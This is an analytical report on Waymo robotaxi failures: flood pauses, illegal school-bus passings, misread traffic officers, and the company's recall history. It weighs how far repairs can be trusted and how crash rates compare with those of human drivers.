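Waymo paused all service in San Francisco ahead of the next storm, starting at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, with no end date, Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Forecasters expected heavy rain combined with king tides, which are unusually high tides, and Mayor Daniel Lurie said that Waymo had agreed to the pause (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026).

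### What a weather limit can do

A weather limit works best when forecasters see the flood coming and the operator takes the whole fleet off the road, so that no car can drive into a creek or block Oak Street. Waymo had paused its Bay Area service on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. A similar pause might well have prevented the San Antonio accident.

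Map changes help with places that flood repeatedly. Engineers can mark a road that dips to the level of a creek and close it to the fleet whenever heavy rain is likely. In San Francisco, they could do the same for the area around Harrison Street in the Mission District, which Barmann calls notoriously flood-prone and where the water reportedly reached about three feet. It would have been harder to predict which manholes on Oak Street would overflow.

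As the Atlanta flood showed, a cloudburst can flood a street before forecasters issue a warning, leaving cars already on the road to handle the water themselves. A warning also covers a large area, while the dangerous water may cover only 50 meters of one street. Waymo could suspend service based on weaker signals, such as radar images of intense rain or reports from its own cars, but it would then shut down more often for storms that cause no flooding.

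Reducing the fleet, as Waymo did before the November storm, is a weaker measure than pausing it. With half as many cars on the road, roughly half as many will encounter flooding, but each remaining car is as likely to get into trouble as before. A smaller fleet does make it easier for staff to answer requests for help.

Bryant Walker Smith told Bloomberg, in a story carried by TTNews, that pausing service was the responsible choice in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to function in bad weather because the rest of the world does. People still need to get to hospitals and jobs in the rain, and some of Waymo's customers will drive themselves instead. Smith also said that Waymo needs data on these situations, probably from a lot of driving, some of it with people at the wheel. Waymo won't collect much of that data if it pauses service in every storm.

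### Do people do any better?

Human drivers often make the same mistake as the robotaxi in San Antonio. The National Weather Service, citing the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. Many of those drivers saw the water and misjudged it. On the morning of the San Francisco storm, firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards.

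Nobody is known to have died in a robotaxi in a flood, but this is very weak evidence that robotaxis are safer in floods than human drivers. Floods kill roughly 100 people in the United States in a typical recent year, perhaps 50 of them in vehicles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or 64 billion miles for each such death. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need about 300 years to drive that far. Its cars could be ten times as dangerous as human drivers in floods and still go decades without a death.

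Counting deaths also favors robotaxis because they often drive empty. The car in Salado Creek had no one in it, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person inside. It would be fairer to compare how often floods sweep cars away, but there are no good national figures for that. If floods sweep away 20 cars for every death in a vehicle, that would be 1,000 cars a year, or one every 3.2 billion miles. Waymo's fleet would take about 15 years to drive that far at the same pace, but it lost a car much sooner. If the true number is 200 cars per death, the interval falls to about 18 months of Waymo's driving, and the two records look much closer. One car swept away, in a flood-prone city, is too little evidence to show whether floods sweep away Waymo's cars more often than human-driven ones.

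A fair comparison would also count miles driven in flood conditions. Waymo suspends service in some of the worst storms, while many people keep driving, often on rural roads where robotaxis don't operate. This makes robotaxis look safer per mile overall, even if they handle water no better than human drivers do.

Robotaxis should eventually have an advantage over human drivers at flooded roads. People who know they should turn around still drive into floods because they are in a hurry, or because they crossed the same spot safely last year. A software rule to stop or turn back would apply on every trip, if the software recognized the water in time and the car had somewhere safe to go.

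## Why do robotaxis pass stopped school buses and misread officers directing traffic?

Unlike a flooded road, a stopped school bus doesn't require a driver to judge how dangerous it is. Its red lights flash, a stop sign on a hinged arm extends from its left side, and drivers must wait until the signals go off. Waymo's cars usually did stop, but in the fall of 2025 some of them then drove on while the arm was still out.

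### How a courtesy feature sent cars past the bus

Waymo's software has features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, which include city buses and school buses. A robotaxi that is blocking a bus trying to pull out, for example, should move. In recall 25E084, which it filed in December 2025, Waymo explained how these features led to the violations:

1. The car stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended.
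2. The software determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software concluded that the car should proceed in order to clear the way.
4. The car drove past the bus while the signals were still on.

The features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. It began with a release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the software began to treat some buses that were loading children as if they were being held up by the robotaxi.

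A fault can stay hidden until engineers change something else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car moves out of the way whenever its software estimates a more than 30% chance that the car is blocking a bus. If the old prediction method gives 5% for a bus with its red lights flashing, the car stays put, and nobody notices that the rule has no exception for school buses. If a new method gives 40% for the same bus, the car moves. The new method might still be better overall, since most buses standing at a curb are about to leave.

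Waymo added the missing exception, so the software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. Fixing the problem there is sensible because the car should then wait even when the prediction is wrong.

The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the arm had retracted. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause, and on October 30 the Field Safety Committee ordered a repair outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it between November 5 and 17. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known case, and the filing mentions no restriction on driving near school buses in the meantime.

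NHTSA's October investigation followed a video from Atlanta of a Waymo car going around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents to be "high", and such incidents had in fact occurred.

### Two different counts

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passings by late November. The two numbers measure different things, though people often quote them as if they were equivalent. The district uses cameras on its buses to count every illegal passing by a Waymo car, whatever the cause. Waymo counted only passings it linked to the fault that also led to a citation, which excludes the one on September 22 because it brought no citation.

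The district's count had risen to 24 by January 20, 2026, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), though Education Week (2026) put it at 23 later that month. Education Week also reported a count from Atlanta.

| Who counted | Number | Period | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | Citations that the company linked to the software fault |
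| Austin's school district | 19 | August to November 2025 | All recorded passings of its buses by Waymo cars |
| Austin's school district | 24 | August 2025 to January 2026 | The same |
| Atlanta's public schools | 9 | May 2025 to January 2026 | All recorded passings of its buses by Waymo cars |

Atlanta's count begins in May, three months before the faulty release, so Waymo's cars had probably been passing some stopped buses for other reasons. Waymo also described a rise in the rate of passings, which suggests that some happened before the release.

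In one of the Austin cases, a robotaxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo evidently didn't agree, since one of its cars passed an Austin bus at 7:55 a.m. on January 12. The district repeated the request that month.

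### After the repair

The district told NHTSA that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's letter about the updates was dated November 5, as Transport Topics reported in *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and the rollout began only that day. Some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, which makes the five incidents weaker evidence against the repair than they seem.

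That can't excuse the later passings. One happened on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, and two more followed on January 12 and 14. The district recorded five more passings between late November and January 20, in roughly five weeks of school, after recording 19 in the 14 or so school weeks before that. The rate fell from about 1.4 a week to about 1, a difference that could easily be chance.

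The January 12 incident shows why the repair wasn't enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car approaching the bus from the opposite direction on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop, but three other cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The robotaxi sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed while it waited for a reply. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it.

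The robotaxi had behaved better than the human drivers around it until the remote worker's answer arrived. The November repair changed the software so that it wouldn't put courtesy to other vehicles ahead of the bus's signals, but it couldn't prevent a remote worker from wrongly telling the car that there were no such signals. One possible explanation is that the red lights were strobing and looked dark in a camera image taken between flashes, but that wouldn't explain how the worker missed two stop arms. The driver behind may also have taken the robotaxi's departure as a sign that it was safe to go.

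Ekbatani reported that Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December, between the recall and this incident. Such a test can show whether a car recognizes a bus and waits, but it is less likely to show what happens when someone in another state gives the car a wrong answer.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into the repair and the causes of the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, slightly fewer than the 3,067 in the recall, perhaps because Waymo has since retired some. NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete. The agency withheld the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing.

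Most of the incidents could have happened after the repair even if it worked fairly well, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the rollout ended, and schools were then in session for roughly 36 weeks before NHTSA opened the query. If 40 of every 100 incidents happened in those nine weeks and the other 60 were spread evenly over the next 36, the rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.7, even though the fleet was growing.

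Waymo's reply makes that reading less plausible. The company said it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). If the incidents also stopped in March, all 60 in the example happened within about 12 school weeks, or five a week. That would mean the November repair did very little and a later change solved the problem.

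The incidents may not have stopped, however. A car can pass a bus without getting a ticket if the bus has no camera or the city doesn't issue tickets from video. The months since March also include a summer break of about ten weeks. Waymo's claim is still encouraging, because Austin had been ticketing the company's cars regularly and had good reason to continue. NHTSA uses a recall query to examine whether a repair worked, and it can ask for a new or wider recall if it concludes that the repair failed.

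### Does it matter that people pass school buses too?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". Before deciding on the recall, the company's Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. Neither Peña's statement nor the recall filing includes the figures.

A rough comparison with human drivers depends on how much of Waymo's driving was in Austin. An association of state school-transport directors has estimated, from one-day surveys of bus drivers, that U.S. drivers illegally pass stopped school buses about 40 million times per school year, or 1.1 million times per school week. Americans drive about 62 billion miles a week, so this is one illegal pass for every 56,000 miles. Austin's cameras recorded about 1.4 illegal passes a week by Waymo cars. If a tenth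 of Waymo's two million weekly miles in the fall of 2025 were in Austin, human drivers would have passed about 3.6 buses a week over the same distance. If only a twentieth were in Austin, the human figure falls to 1.8, which is nearly the same as Waymo's.

The estimate could be off by several times in either direction. Cameras may miss passings that a bus driver would report. Robotaxis drive a lot at night, when there are no school buses, while people drive a lot on freeways, where school buses don't stop for children. Comparing passings per encounter with a stopped bus would be much better. NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of encounters, and school-bus cameras could supply the same figure for human drivers.

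Waymo's claim is plausible, and its cars may have been no worse than human drivers even before the repair. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus may also do less harm on average than a human driver who does, because its software keeps checking for pedestrians. Waymo argued this in the filing, writing that the sensors "remained fully functional" as the car drove past.

Sensors help less the faster the car is moving. Suppose a child runs out from in front of the bus and will be in the car's path in half a second, and the car takes 0.2 seconds to react before braking hard. At 5 mph, the car stops in about half a second, after traveling less than a meter. At 20 mph, it is still going about 15 mph when the child reaches its path. No sensor can detect a child through a bus, which is why the law requires drivers to stop rather than just slow down and look.

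As with the closed freeway lanes, the lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Drivers who illegally pass school buses kill only a few children a year in the United States, perhaps one for every ten million passings. A few dozen robotaxi passings would almost certainly have killed no one, even if each had been much more dangerous than a typical human driver's.

The comparison weakens the case for taking Waymo's cars off the road during school hours. Some of the passengers would have traveled with human drivers instead, and on January 12 five human drivers passed the same bus as the robotaxi. Austin's request still had some merit, because many of the cars on the road at any given time are empty, and driving an empty car past a school bus has little benefit. Waymo could have kept those cars parked, or away from bus routes, until it had shown that the repair worked.

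Human drivers' record is a poor excuse for the robotaxis' fault. Drivers pass stopped school buses forty million times a year because they are impatient or inattentive, and police try to deter them with fines, which are $300 in Austin. Waymo can update its whole fleet, so it's reasonable to expect more of it when the violations continue after a repair.

### The officer who disappeared from view

Waymo's other recall of November 19, 2026 also covered its whole fleet and concerned intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reported that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed.

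Because of the defect, a car that stops for an officer's hand signal may not stay stopped and could enter the intersection without permission, according to *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a report on NHTSA's notice by the Chinese news site Jiemian (界面新闻). Together, the two accounts suggest that the car stopped for the officer, lost sight of the officer and started moving again, much as other Waymo cars had stopped for school buses and then left too early.

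The recall covers software older than the September 17, 2026 release, and Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6. If the September release contained the repair, the rollout took about seven weeks, compared with 12 days for the school bus repair. Waymo may have treated the problem as routine. A spokesperson quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) called the two November recalls "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety.

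It's too early to judge whether the repair will last. Officers direct traffic by hand much less often than school buses stop, so a few months without a failure would be weak evidence.

### Why an order to wait is hard to follow

Most of what a robotaxi responds to is visible while it matters. A red light means stop for as long as it is red, and a pedestrian is in the way until they have crossed. But an officer's order to stop lasts longer than the raised palm that signals it. The officer may lower the arm, turn to face other drivers or disappear behind a truck, and the stopped drivers must still wait.

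If a truck hides the officer for two seconds and the software updates its picture of the surroundings ten times a second, it gets 20 pictures without the officer, possibly all showing a green light. If the software decides from the current picture alone, the car will go as soon as it gets the first of these.

Engineers can make the software store the order, but then they have to decide when it should expire. The officer may walk away while the truck is still in the way. If the order never expires, the car will block the intersection, but if it expires after five seconds and the truck takes ten to move, the car will go too early. A remote assistant could tell the car whether the officer has gone, but the January incident in Austin shows that the answer may be wrong.

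A school bus's stop arm raises a similar difficulty. It carries the same red octagon as an ordinary stop sign, but drivers must stay stopped for it instead of going once they have checked for traffic. Passing traffic can also hide the sign as easily as it can hide an officer.

The rules also depend on the road and the state. In Texas, drivers coming toward a stopped school bus don't have to stop if a median or barrier separates them from it, but a turn lane doesn't count. East Oltorf Street in Austin has such a lane. In Washington state, oncoming drivers don't have to stop on a road with three or more marked lanes, so a car that applied Washington's rule on East Oltorf would drive past the bus. A company can program each state's law, but the car must also classify the road correctly, and an old map may lack a new median.

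To respond to a hand signal, the car first has to decide whether the person giving it has any authority. The person might be a police officer, a road worker with a sign, a parking attendant or a pedestrian waving thanks. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't an officer waves it through a red light, or if an officer directs it onto a highway that it isn't allowed to use. Hogan argues that driving is social as well as rule-based, and that drivers improvise an order among themselves when the usual one breaks down. In another example, a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break.

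Even when the car recognizes an officer, it has to work out whom the officer is addressing. An officer may hold up a palm to traffic from the north while beckoning traffic from the west with the other hand. A human driver can usually tell who is being addressed from eye contact or the way the officer's body is turned. At 40 meters, a hand may be only a few pixels wide in a camera image.

Learning from examples also has limits, because officers directing traffic are rare in ordinary driving data and their gestures vary. School buses are common, but human drivers often break the law around them, so software that learned only by imitating people would learn some of their violations too. If it also treated other cars' movements as a clue to whether the road was open, the four cars that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street would have misled it. Waymo hasn't published how much of this behavior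 its software learns and how much its engineers write as explicit rules.

Explicit rules can set the order of priority, so that an officer's signal overrides a traffic light and a school bus's signals override the duty not to hold up other vehicles. The 2025 fault was a mistake in such an ordering, and it was fairly easy to correct once engineers had found it. But the ordering helps only if the car correctly identifies the signal. If a robotaxi mistook a waving pedestrian for an officer, following the rule would make it run a red light.

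Robotaxis could limit the harm from misreading people's signals by requiring more evidence to go than to stop. A car could stop for almost anyone who holds up a hand, but enter an intersection against a red light only if its software calculates a very high probability that an officer has directed it to. But pranksters could then stop cars, and a robotaxi waiting for more evidence might block an intersection where an officer is trying to clear traffic, such as during a blackout.

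Waiting causes much less disruption around school buses, because children usually get on or off within a minute or two and the drivers behind the robotaxi are supposed to be waiting anyway. If the software detects what might be a school bus with its signals on, the car could stay where it is until the bus leaves, or require two remote workers to agree before it passes. Under either rule, the robotaxi on East Oltorf Street would probably have kept waiting.

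## Do these failures share causes, and do the repairs last?

Waymo filed eight recalls over these failures between February 2024 and November 2026. The table lists them in the order the company decided on them. It leaves out Cruise and Zoox, whose smaller fleets had fewer chances to repeat a failure.

| Problem | First listed event | Remedy on all cars | Decision to recall | First event to decision | Kind of remedy | Known recurrence |
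|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | Dec 11, 2023 | Jan 12, 2024 | Feb 7, 2024 | 58 days | New software | None confirmed, though a car followed a towed tree in May 2024 |
| Utility pole | May 21, 2024 | June 6, 2024 | June 5, 2024 | 15 days | New software and map | None known |
| Gates and chains | Dec 4, 2022 | Dec 26, 2024 | May 1, 2025 | 29 months | New software | At least 13 collisions by June 2026 |
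| School buses | Sept 22, 2025 | Nov 17, 2025 | Dec 2, 2025 | 71 days | New software | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified |
| Flooded roads | Apr 20, 2026 | Apr 20, 2026 (interim) | Apr 24, 2026 | 4 days | Narrower scope of operation | Car stuck in Atlanta on May 20 |
| Construction zones | Apr 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | June 8, 2026 | 58 days | New software, more remote assistance | 11 entries in the autumn |
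| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | No final remedy yet | By Nov 19, 2026 | At most 49 days | No freeway driving | Too early to judge |
| Officers directing traffic | No date reported | Nov 6, 2026 | By Nov 19, 2026 | Unknown | New software | Too early to judge |

The dates for the two November recalls come from Rivers and Claims Journal, and the other dates come from Waymo's filings. In the towed-pickup filing that NHTSA published, Waymo dated its decision February 7, 2023, ten months before the crash. The year must be a misprint for 2024.

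### What a short gap means

Waymo took 29 months to go from the first event to a recall decision for gates, but that looks more like an exception than the start of a trend toward faster decisions. The same step took 58 days both in early 2024 and in the spring of 2026, 15 days for the pole, and 4 days for floods.

A quick recall decision also doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Waymo decided on the flood recall within four days but apparently still had no final remedy seven months later. It decided on the gates recall 126 days after the last car received the new software. For other people on the road, the time from the first event to a repair on every car matters more than the time to a decision. That repair took 16 days for the pole, 32 for the pickup, 56 for school buses, 79 for construction zones and 753 for gates, and several of the repairs didn't fully work.

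The starting date is uncertain too, because it is only the date of the first event that the company noticed and linked to the defect. NHTSA thought earlier school bus incidents were likely. For flooding, the gap would be about seven months instead of four days if it were measured from the Phoenix storm the previous September. A company that monitors its cars better will find its first event earlier, and may then seem slower to act.

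Fleet growth alone can shorten the gap, even if the company is no more alert than before. Suppose a company acts after the fifth event of a kind, and each car averages one every 250 years. A fleet of 500 cars has two events a year, so it reaches five in two and a half years. A fleet of 4,000 reaches five in less than four months.

### Four possible shared causes

Waymo didn't give a cause in any of its first six recall filings, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the descriptions of the defects, which explain little about the failures involving gates and floods.

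| Problem | Failed to recognize it | Recognized it but set the wrong priority | Side effect of a software release | Too little remote help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | No, mispredicted its path | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Utility pole | Partly | Partly | No sign | No sign |
| Gates and chains | Probably in some cases | Possibly in some cases | No sign | No sign |
| School buses | No, before the repair | Yes | Yes | No, but a wrong answer in January 2026 |
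| Flooded roads | No | Probably | No sign | No sign |
| Construction zones | Yes in Phoenix, possibly in the Bay Area | Possibly in the Bay Area | No sign | Possibly |

The most likely shared cause is software that sets the wrong priorities. Waymo's software prioritized clearing the way over waiting for a school bus, and may have prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of closed lanes. The pole crash is a borderline case because, according to the filing NHTSA published, the perception software gave the pole a low damage score. The planning software may therefore have weighed its options correctly but used a wrong score.

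But almost any bad decision about something the car has detected can be called a wrong priority, so these faults may have little in common in the code. If they had a single cause, the school bus repair of November 2025 might have prevented some of the freeway entries the following spring. More likely, each repair corrected one ranking among many. Software that weighs 20 considerations against one another has to rank 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). When engineers rank a school bus's signals above the duty to clear the way, they correct one pair and learn little about the other 189.

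Software releases explain fewer of the recalls. Each recall form gives production dates for the faulty software. For the school bus problem, Waymo gave a start date of August 20, 2025, when it issued the release that exposed the fault. For the other five problems, the start date is March 17, 2022. This suggests that those weaknesses predate recent updates, although Waymo may use that date whenever it hasn't traced a fault to a particular release. Cruise's 2023 collision with a bus is the other documented case of a release introducing a fault.

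A shortage of remote staff better explains the failures during the San Francisco blackout than it explains any of the recalls. Remote staff can help only after a car sends a request, and software that has misclassified a closed lane as open would not trigger one. Construction zones are a partial exception, since Waymo gave its remote staff more ability to help cars that had already entered one. In Austin, the car did send a request about the school bus, but more staff might not have improved the response.

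The situations are more alike than the software faults. In most of them, something temporary overrides the map or the usual rules. Cones close a marked lane, an officer overrules a green light, or water blocks a road that was open an hour earlier. The pole collision is an exception, because the pole was a permanent part of the alley. A pattern like this is easy to find afterwards, but it could still help engineers decide what to test, because they can list in advance the things that override a lane or a signal.

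In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) studied 42 crashes and 5,328 disengagements, in which a test car's software gave up control or its driver took over. Companies had reported these to California over about 1.1 million miles of testing. The researchers attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning software, which perceives the surroundings and makes decisions. This is broadly consistent with the recalls, but the study's data are old and come from test cars with drivers.

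*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia and colleagues, 2020) sorted 499 bugs in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, into 13 root causes, which was possible because the researchers could read the code. Nobody outside Waymo can study its recalls this way. The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA describe speeds, movements and damage, but usually not what the software got wrong. Researchers can use these reports to count how often robotaxis hit gates, but can only guess how many of those gates the software had detected.

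### Changing the driving or avoiding the situation

Six of the eight remedies changed how the cars drive, but the other two, for floods and closed freeway lanes, have so far changed only where and when they drive. In June 2026, Waymo wrote on the form for construction zones that its cars "operate using the latest scope of operation", meaning the limits on where and when they drive. In July, it replaced this with a statement that the cars receive the latest software. The flood filing still had the scope wording, and NHTSA marked that recall "Remedy Not Supplied" in its reply.

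Restricting where and when robotaxis drive can work very well if the company always knows when a car is about to break the restriction. Freeways are fixed on the map, so a car that never uses them can't enter a closed freeway lane. Flood risk has to be forecast, though, and Waymo's flood restriction failed in Atlanta within a month.

Avoiding freeways also leaves the software untested there. If Waymo's cars stay off freeways all winter, the absence of entries into closed freeway lanes won't be evidence that the software can now recognize them.

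Waymo's pole repair combined the two approaches by changing how the software responds to poles and adding hard road edges to the map between poles and the driving surface. If the software still underestimates a pole, the car should avoid the edge in front of it. Engineers can't easily add a similar backup for a chain or an officer, because the map can't show where an officer will be standing.

### How many clean encounters are enough?

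Suppose a repaired car fails with probability p each time it meets the situation, and the encounters are independent of one another. The probability of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

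When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 encounters without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, according to a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if there is one failure.

That is feasible for school buses. If the fleet met 2,000 stopped buses per school week (an invented number), it would reach 3,000 encounters in a week and a half. But a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean two illegal passings a week.

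A pickup towed backwards at an angle is much rarer. If the fleet drives four million miles a week and meets one every 50 million miles, it will take about 720 years to collect 3,000 encounters. So the lack of a confirmed recurrence is weak evidence that the repair worked. The known recurrences involve situations that robotaxis meet fairly often, such as buses, gates, roadwork and heavy rain. The pickup repair may be better than the repairs for those situations, or the cars may never have met another pickup towed that way.

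It is easier to show that a repair has helped than to show that the repaired car is safe. If cars had been failing in one out of ten encounters with a hazard, 29 encounters in a row without a failure would be enough to reject, at 95% confidence, the idea that the failure rate had not changed.

Real encounters are rarely independent, though. Suppose a fleet passes 100 closed ramps 30 times each without an error, and a car that can handle a ramp once can handle it every time. Those 3,000 passes then amount to only about 100 separate tests, so the upper bound on the error rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, so encounters with closures may well be linked in a similar way.

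The count should also restart when the software changes, because encounters with an old release are evidence about the new one only if engineers have good reason to think the two behave the same way.

### Simulations and test tracks

Engineers can simulate encounters that the cars don't meet on the road. They can replay the recording of the Phoenix pickup thousands of times overnight, varying its angle, its speed and the light. The rule of three still applies, but only to the kinds of situations they simulate. If the simulated lidar detects a chain more easily than the real one does, 3,000 runs without a failure may be very weak evidence that the real car will avoid one.

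Tests on a closed course use real sensors and real chains. At five minutes a run, 3,000 runs would take 250 hours, which is feasible for a large company, but runs that all use the same few chains in the same parking lot are far from independent. The course may be more useful for checking the simulator. If a real car and a simulated one detect the same chain at about the same distance, engineers have more reason to trust the simulator with chains they haven't physically tested.

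Someone still has to think of a situation before it can be tested. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes a Waymo program that runs simulations based on road recordings, test-track recordings and synthetic data. The program tests conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. A chain, a flooded lane or a waiting school bus wouldn't qualify, so a car could do very well in this program and still have most of the faults that later led to Waymo's recalls. Waymo has other tests, but it hasn't published results for those situations.

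Testing can also miss failures that occur only when ordinary situations combine. Philip Koopman's blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. It hit the pole because it was pulling over and the map made the space around the pole look safe for that. Separate tests of driving down alleys and pulling over on ordinary streets could both have gone well.

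### Checking an update for new faults

An update can improve software on average and still make it worse in particular cases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) studies this problem in image-recognition software. It defines a "negative flip" as an error the new version makes on an input the old version got right, and it proposes a training method that makes such flips less common.

An update to a driving system can reduce the total number of failures and still introduce new ones. Suppose engineers run two versions through 10,000 recorded situations, and the old one fails in 100 and the new one in 60. If the old version handled 20 of those 60 correctly, the update has introduced 20 new failures. Waymo's August 2025 release may have reduced failures overall while introducing a fault in how its cars respond to stopped school buses.

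The obvious safeguard is to rerun the recorded situations for every release and have engineers examine each new failure, even when the average result is good. The test also has to cover the whole driving system, because the school bus fault came from two parts of the software acting together, and a test of either part alone could easily have missed it.

Companies can also try an update on a few cars first, though a small trial can miss a rare fault. Waymo's update reached most of its fleet about four weeks after its release date, and the first known violation came only after that. If the fault appeared in one of every 500 encounters with a stopped school bus and the first cars met 200 buses, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no violation. Many schools were also on summer break for part of August, so fewer school buses were running.

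An urgent repair is itself an update, with less time for testing. Waymo began installing the school bus repair six days after deciding to release it, following what it called "successful validation", but didn't describe the tests. A slower release might have been better tested, but the cars would have kept passing buses in the meantime unless Waymo had restricted them.

In Europe and Japan, UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to have a process for assessing whether a software update affects the systems that regulators have approved. NHTSA doesn't approve cars or updates in advance, so in the United States, whether anyone checks an update for new faults depends mostly on the company.

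### Are frequent recalls a good sign?

Waymo sees its recalls as evidence that it takes safety seriously. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, reported that when the company announced the school bus recall, it said high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". This view has some merit. Waymo found the first violation through its own monitoring, and its Safety Board decided on the recall the day before NHTSA sent the company a list of questions about the Texas incidents, although the agency had been investigating since October. Human drivers also make many of the same mistakes, without having to file a public report with a chronology.

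Treating every recall as a disgrace would also discourage companies from looking for faults, or encourage them to describe faults as narrowly as possible. A company that files eight recalls is probably safer for pedestrians than one that hides a video.

Critics can reply that the companies are testing on the public. In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash*, Koopman asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing until a crash revealed it. Neither the people near the alley where the car crashed nor the children getting off school buses in Austin had agreed to take part in a test.

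Which view is more convincing depends on the recall. Few people would have thought to test a pickup towed backwards at an angle, and Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA four days after they happened. But wooden poles and school buses are common on American streets, and Waymo should have found those faults first. The critics' case is strongest for the freeway entries in the autumn, because they came after a repair.

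The filings can't show how good Waymo's testing is overall, because a fault that engineers find and correct before a release never needs a recall. All six problems that led Waymo to issue recalls before November 2026 had already occurred on public roads, but the company may have caught hundreds of others before release, or very few.

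## How do robotaxis compare with human drivers on crashes, and what do the figures leave out?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

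| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The rates and reductions come from Waymo. The crash counts are calculated from those figures, and the intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on the counts. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark, which are probably larger.

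The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in these crashes after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% after 220 million. The figure would have risen by the same amount if the count had stayed at three while the mileage increased. That is little evidence that the cars improved, because a fleet with three such crashes in 170 million miles has about a 17% chance of having none in the next 100 million. The count may also be incomplete, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

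### How the human benchmark is built

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by the company's own researchers, including a study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano and colleagues (2025).

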